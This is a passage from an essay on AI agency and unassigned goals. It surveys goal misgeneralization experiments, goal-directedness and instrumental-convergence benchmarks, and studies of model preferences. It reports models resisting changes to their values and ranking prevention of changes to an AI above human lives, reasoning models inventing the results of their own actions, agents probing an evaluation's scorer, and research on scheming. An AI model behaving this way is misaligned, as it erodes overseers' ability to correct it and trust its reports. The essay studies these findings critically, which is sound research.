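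Roli and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of an agent from a real one by observing it. They mention a spot of red light at a San Francisco museum that seems to dodge visitors' hands but only follows a simple feedback rule. They answer that their theory still explains more about organisms, such as how they repair themselves. That is a good reason for biologists to study agency in their sense, but it gives engineers no reason to expect an imitation to be less capable. Proponents of the scaling argument usually care about what systems can do.

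### Agency without life

Some philosophers attribute a limited agency to systems that are not alive. Patrick Butlin argues in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Some of them also use a model of their environment to look ahead, and he thinks we can reasonably describe these as capable of acting for reasons. For example, a chess program that rejects a move because its model predicts the loss of a rook has a reason in this modest sense, even if it doesn't mind losing.

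Leonard Dung proposes in "Understanding Artificial Agency" that we describe a system's agency by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, and by its abilities to affect the world directly, plan far ahead and act for reasons. This would replace the search for a single line between agents and everything else. A bacterium might be quite autonomous but have no long-term plans, while a chess program might plan far ahead but have little autonomy. People could agree on both descriptions and still disagree about which system to call an agent.

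Jaeger thinks the word "agent" causes confusion. He told his interviewer that an AI "agent" is just software that has a list of tasks and can pursue one or another by itself, which is completely different from agency in a living system. He may be right that they differ, but that alone doesn't establish his conclusion, which is about general intelligence. If minimal agency and planning are enough for a system to achieve many kinds of goals, it can have general intelligence in the proponents' sense without being an agent in Jaeger's sense.

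*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) accepts much of what Jaeger says about nature. It describes agency as a key driver of the development of intelligence in living things, because agents learn and solve problems better. But it holds that AI systems can also have agency, and that agency is a core part of how they can become more intelligent. It warns that agency also makes them riskier, because solving a problem involves finding and starting on subgoals that the user may not have expected.

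## Checking trained systems for goals nobody specified

The maze system that pursued red things and the pebble collector that took up revenge were both imaginary. Researchers have also looked for unsupplied goals in systems they have trained, and people often run together four different things they might find. Suppose engineers train a robot vacuum cleaner to clean flats. It might surprise them in any of these ways:

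- It learns to push doors open because there is dust behind them. Opening doors is a subgoal that serves its assigned task.
- In every flat it trained in, the dust was under a bed. In a new flat it goes under a spotless bed and ignores a dusty hall. It has a learned goal that differs from the objective.
- Given a choice of equally dusty rooms, it always picks the kitchen over the study and the study over the bedroom, though no reward ever depended on this. It has a stable preference that nobody trained for.
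- Left switched on in a clean flat with no instructions, it starts arranging the shoes by size, and goes back to them if someone interrupts it. It has set itself a task.

Nobody in this dispute denies that a machine could learn to open doors. Going under the bed counts as goal-setting, except to some critics who require a system to choose its goal. Those critics would probably accept only the shoes example.

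Most of these also have duller explanations. The robot may end up under beds by accident, or pick the kitchen because the menu lists it first. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that people don't want) with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for swans or just named two things in front of her. The anecdote alone can't show which, just as a story about a robot and some shoes can't show whether the robot has a goal nobody specified.

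### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that behave much like the imaginary maze system on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

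An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so counting the coins it gets can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the trained agent got the moved coin 59.13% of the time and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from a goal of getting coins.

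The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet another part of the same system, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to value being near the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin.

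In a second game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had. The agent had come to pursue keys even when they couldn't help it open more chests.

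A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only habits such as "jump at a gap" and "otherwise go right". Langosco and colleagues propose a test for this. It compares how probable a path is if the system is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the system is following a fixed rule. If both ideas were equally likely beforehand, then

P(goal | path) = p_goal / (p_goal + p_rule)

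where p_goal is the average probability of the path over many possible goals, and p_rule is the average over many possible rules. They tried this out in a small grid. A path leading reliably to where the target used to be scored 0.9999, while a path that got stuck when the starting point moved scored about 0.07. But these were paths that the researchers constructed to check the formula, and the calculation soon becomes impractical for anything as complicated as a video game. They also say that their experiments don't show the kind of learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues described. So the sceptic may be right about what goes on inside the agent. From the outside, it gets to the right-hand end past different obstacles in every level, which is more than a stone rolling downhill can do.

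Critics can also point out that the result depended heavily on the training levels people chose. When just 2% of those levels had the coin in a random place, agents were much less likely to run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the test. The designers could therefore have prevented the mistake fairly easily. But the objective they wrote down had nothing to do with going right.

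This experiment bears directly on the charge of circularity because a doubter can run it and must then accept the result or say what else a goal requires. It also rules out the explanation that the agent copied its goal from something a person wrote, since the agent learned only from pixels and rewards.

### How hard language models try

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and users usually give them their goals in words. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to reach such a goal. They compare the model's average result, R, with the result of acting at random, R₀, and the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities, R*:

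goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

They estimate R* by testing the relevant abilities one at a time. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm, but they would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. Its score is then 1.5/2 = 0.75.

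Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the maximum score, and most of the others scored clearly below it on at least some tasks.

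Everitt and colleagues mention that the models may stop measuring early because developers trained them to keep their answers short. They would then be balancing two goals, much as an animal balances looking for food against saving energy. The models are also old now, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their own actions. Still, the results suggest that a model can be able to do every part of a task and not do the whole task as well as it could. That matters for any argument that infers from a system's abilities that it will pursue its goals as single-mindedly as Omohundro's chess robot.

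A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that a language-model agent handled instrumental goals well but was influenced by irrelevant things that looked like goals. The researchers also tested whether they could read information about the goal from the network's internal activity. Such readings could eventually help distinguish a goal from a set of habits.

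Instrumental goals such as avoiding shutdown are harder to test. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) by He and colleagues, gives a model 76 tasks, and a second model judges whether the answers contain reasoning directed at such goals. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used it to track OLMo-3-7B-Think through the later stages of training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

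The share of answers with reasoning about instrumental goals rose from 25.0% after the imitation stage to 38.2% after the comparisons and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. The fall is evidence against the claim that more optimisation always strengthens instrumental goals.

The height of the peak is doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point. The drop between the imitation stage and the final version is better supported. Such reasoning disappeared from thirteen tasks and appeared in three, and the judges agreed on 88% of the final version's answers. Still, the evidence comes from one family of models and a small set of tasks. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which might hide such reasoning if the later versions take longer to reach it.

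Alparslan and colleagues point out that an answer containing this reasoning doesn't establish that the model has the goal. A novelist can explain a murderer's motives without wanting to kill anyone. For the same reason, the low final figure doesn't prove that the model has no such goal. The result still counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning pushes a system steadily towards self-preservation. The pebble collector hides the switch because it would otherwise lose pebbles, whereas a model trained on separate maths problems has little to lose by stopping after each one.

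### Consistent choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had trained for. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets.

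They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for some inconsistency, and modelled the model's choices as

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and spreads of 0.6 and 0.8, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose the first about 73% of the time.

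These utilities can fit badly, unlike the utility function for the twitching robot, and they fit smaller models worse. They also helped predict answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire when the model could name any painting in the museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI intended this. Its choices also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed.

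Other researchers doubt that a model has one set of preferences to find. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices during tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. On average, 60.8% of the 50 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of these settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and for the typical pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

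These shifts weren't just noise. In a related experiment on which countries a model prefers, changing the task significantly altered 37% of one model's comparisons, while rewording the question altered 10%. But the overall order of the 50 outcomes was nearly the same in every setting, with an average correlation of 0.96. The models reliably preferred saving lives to getting money, and getting money to being in debt. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts may also come from the models' predictions of what readers expect. If so, we can't infer from the shifts that the models have no preferences of their own.

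*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that no single ranking with random noise added can explain the inconsistencies. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it had one ranking and the same kind of noise for every outcome, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models in the study broke this rule significantly often. When asked whom to sacrifice, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Mazeika's formula lets the spread of the noise vary between outcomes, so it can explain some violations of the rule, but not a cycle like this one.

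Another reason for caution is that models' choices can vary with the order of the options, the persona the model has adopted and the way researchers present the task, according to work cited in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise the same problem for surveys of which culture's values a model shares, where the results may reflect the survey's design rather than the model.

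A rough order of preference survives across settings, but the details depend heavily on the setting. People's preferences are somewhat like this too. The rough order is also the least surprising part. Nearly everyone who writes about life and debt prefers life, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models come to share preferences because they learn from much the same text.

### Whether the preferences affect what a model does

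A model could rank outcomes consistently without caring about any of them, as a sports journalist can rank teams she doesn't support. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences make models work harder. They first measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant proposal, report on a technical failure or translation. If it won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other.

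Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. The models had room to improve, because judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the instructions urged the models to do well. The models also did worse work than usual when the prize was harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

The result doesn't prove that the models have no preferences, since a conscientious translator also does equally good work for every client, whichever charity the client supports. Nor does it show that the models ignore consequences altogether, given how they reacted to harmful ones. But a goal, in the sense that matters to the scaling argument, is something a system acts to bring about, and the models didn't act on their rankings in these tasks.

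Models' choices do seem to depend partly on preferences about the work itself. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. Some choices offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Models chose the short version more often when the job was tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The researchers compared jobs that needed about the same amount of output, so a general wish to write less can't explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

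Wang and colleagues also tested what they call "leisure". They let models write freely, then used a language model to compose questions that would lead to similar writing. They mixed these with real questions from Quora. Given a choice, nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every kind of real question, including requests for explanations and troubleshooting help.

The leisure result may reflect a preference for a style of question rather than for leisure. A language model wrote the leisure questions, people with varying writing skill wrote the others, and the models generally preferred well-written questions. The tedium result is harder to explain away, because the two versions of each job differed only in length.

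Wang and colleagues describe many of these preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies presumably want models that will readily sort a long list. The researchers couldn't trace where the preferences came from because they had no access to the models from before the later stages of training. The training text is a plausible source. People have complained about boring work in many novels, emails and forum posts, and a system that learned to predict their words could have picked up the same aversion.

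A preference learned from people would still have real effects, and nobody would have intended it, but it would be weaker evidence about where goals come from. If a model dislikes tedium because the people it learned from disliked it, training has passed on an existing preference. A critic could fairly say that this explains goals by starting with creatures that have them. The CoinRun agent is far simpler, but it is better evidence on this point because no one had written "go right" anywhere for it to copy.

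### Tasks that systems choose or propose

Wang and colleagues also gave the models "free time", in which they could do anything. When asked to write, the models produced very similar essays. Another model classed 336 of 400 essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were common topics. The models differed more when they had a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 tended to read astronomy news. More capable models used the tools more and covered more topics.

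Nobody told GPT 5.4 to read about astronomy, so it chose that task in a fairly ordinary sense. But the researchers had told it to do something, and any pastime would have satisfied that instruction. This is a small version of the case in which a designer tells a machine to find a project of its own. Kate's choice of surgery went further because she came to value surgery for its own sake. The sessions lasted at most ten turns, too few to show whether a model would have returned to its astronomy after an interruption or given up anything else for it, though an experiment could test both.

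In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model sets itself problems about short computer programs as part of its training. There are three types of problem: working out what a given program outputs for a given input, finding an input that makes a given program produce a given output, and writing a program that matches examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs each proposed program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same result. The model then tries to solve the problems, and both its proposals and its solutions can contribute to its training.

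This answers one version of Roitblat's objection that designers supply the problem as well as the method, because here no person writes the individual problems. But the designers chose the three types of problem, the checks and the rule that decides which proposals earn a reward. If the rule rewards problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, since these are good practice, then a proposer that finds them is achieving a goal it was given, like a teacher who writes her own exercises for a syllabus that someone else set. It couldn't switch from programming to geometry, because a geometry problem would fail the check and earn nothing.

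The companies describe the same division of labour when they report how they use AI in their own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and added that "people still set our research priorities". In a post the same month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

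Anthropic's figure does not show that a machine is setting the agenda, because people still supervise the work and leading a project doesn't require having decided that it was worth doing. The exact number is also somewhat uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both companies describe systems that take on increasingly large assigned goals and find more of the subgoals themselves. This supports the proponents' claim about achieving goals but provides little evidence about whether systems will set their own.

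Systems in use can nevertheless acquire aims that nobody assigned. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had pursued an unassigned aim, which seemed mainly to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. This may have been only a subgoal, since knowing how a test is scored helps an agent do well on it. To rule that out, researchers would have to check whether such agents keep investigating the scorer when doing so can no longer improve their score, just as the agent in the maze kept collecting keys after it had enough for every chest.
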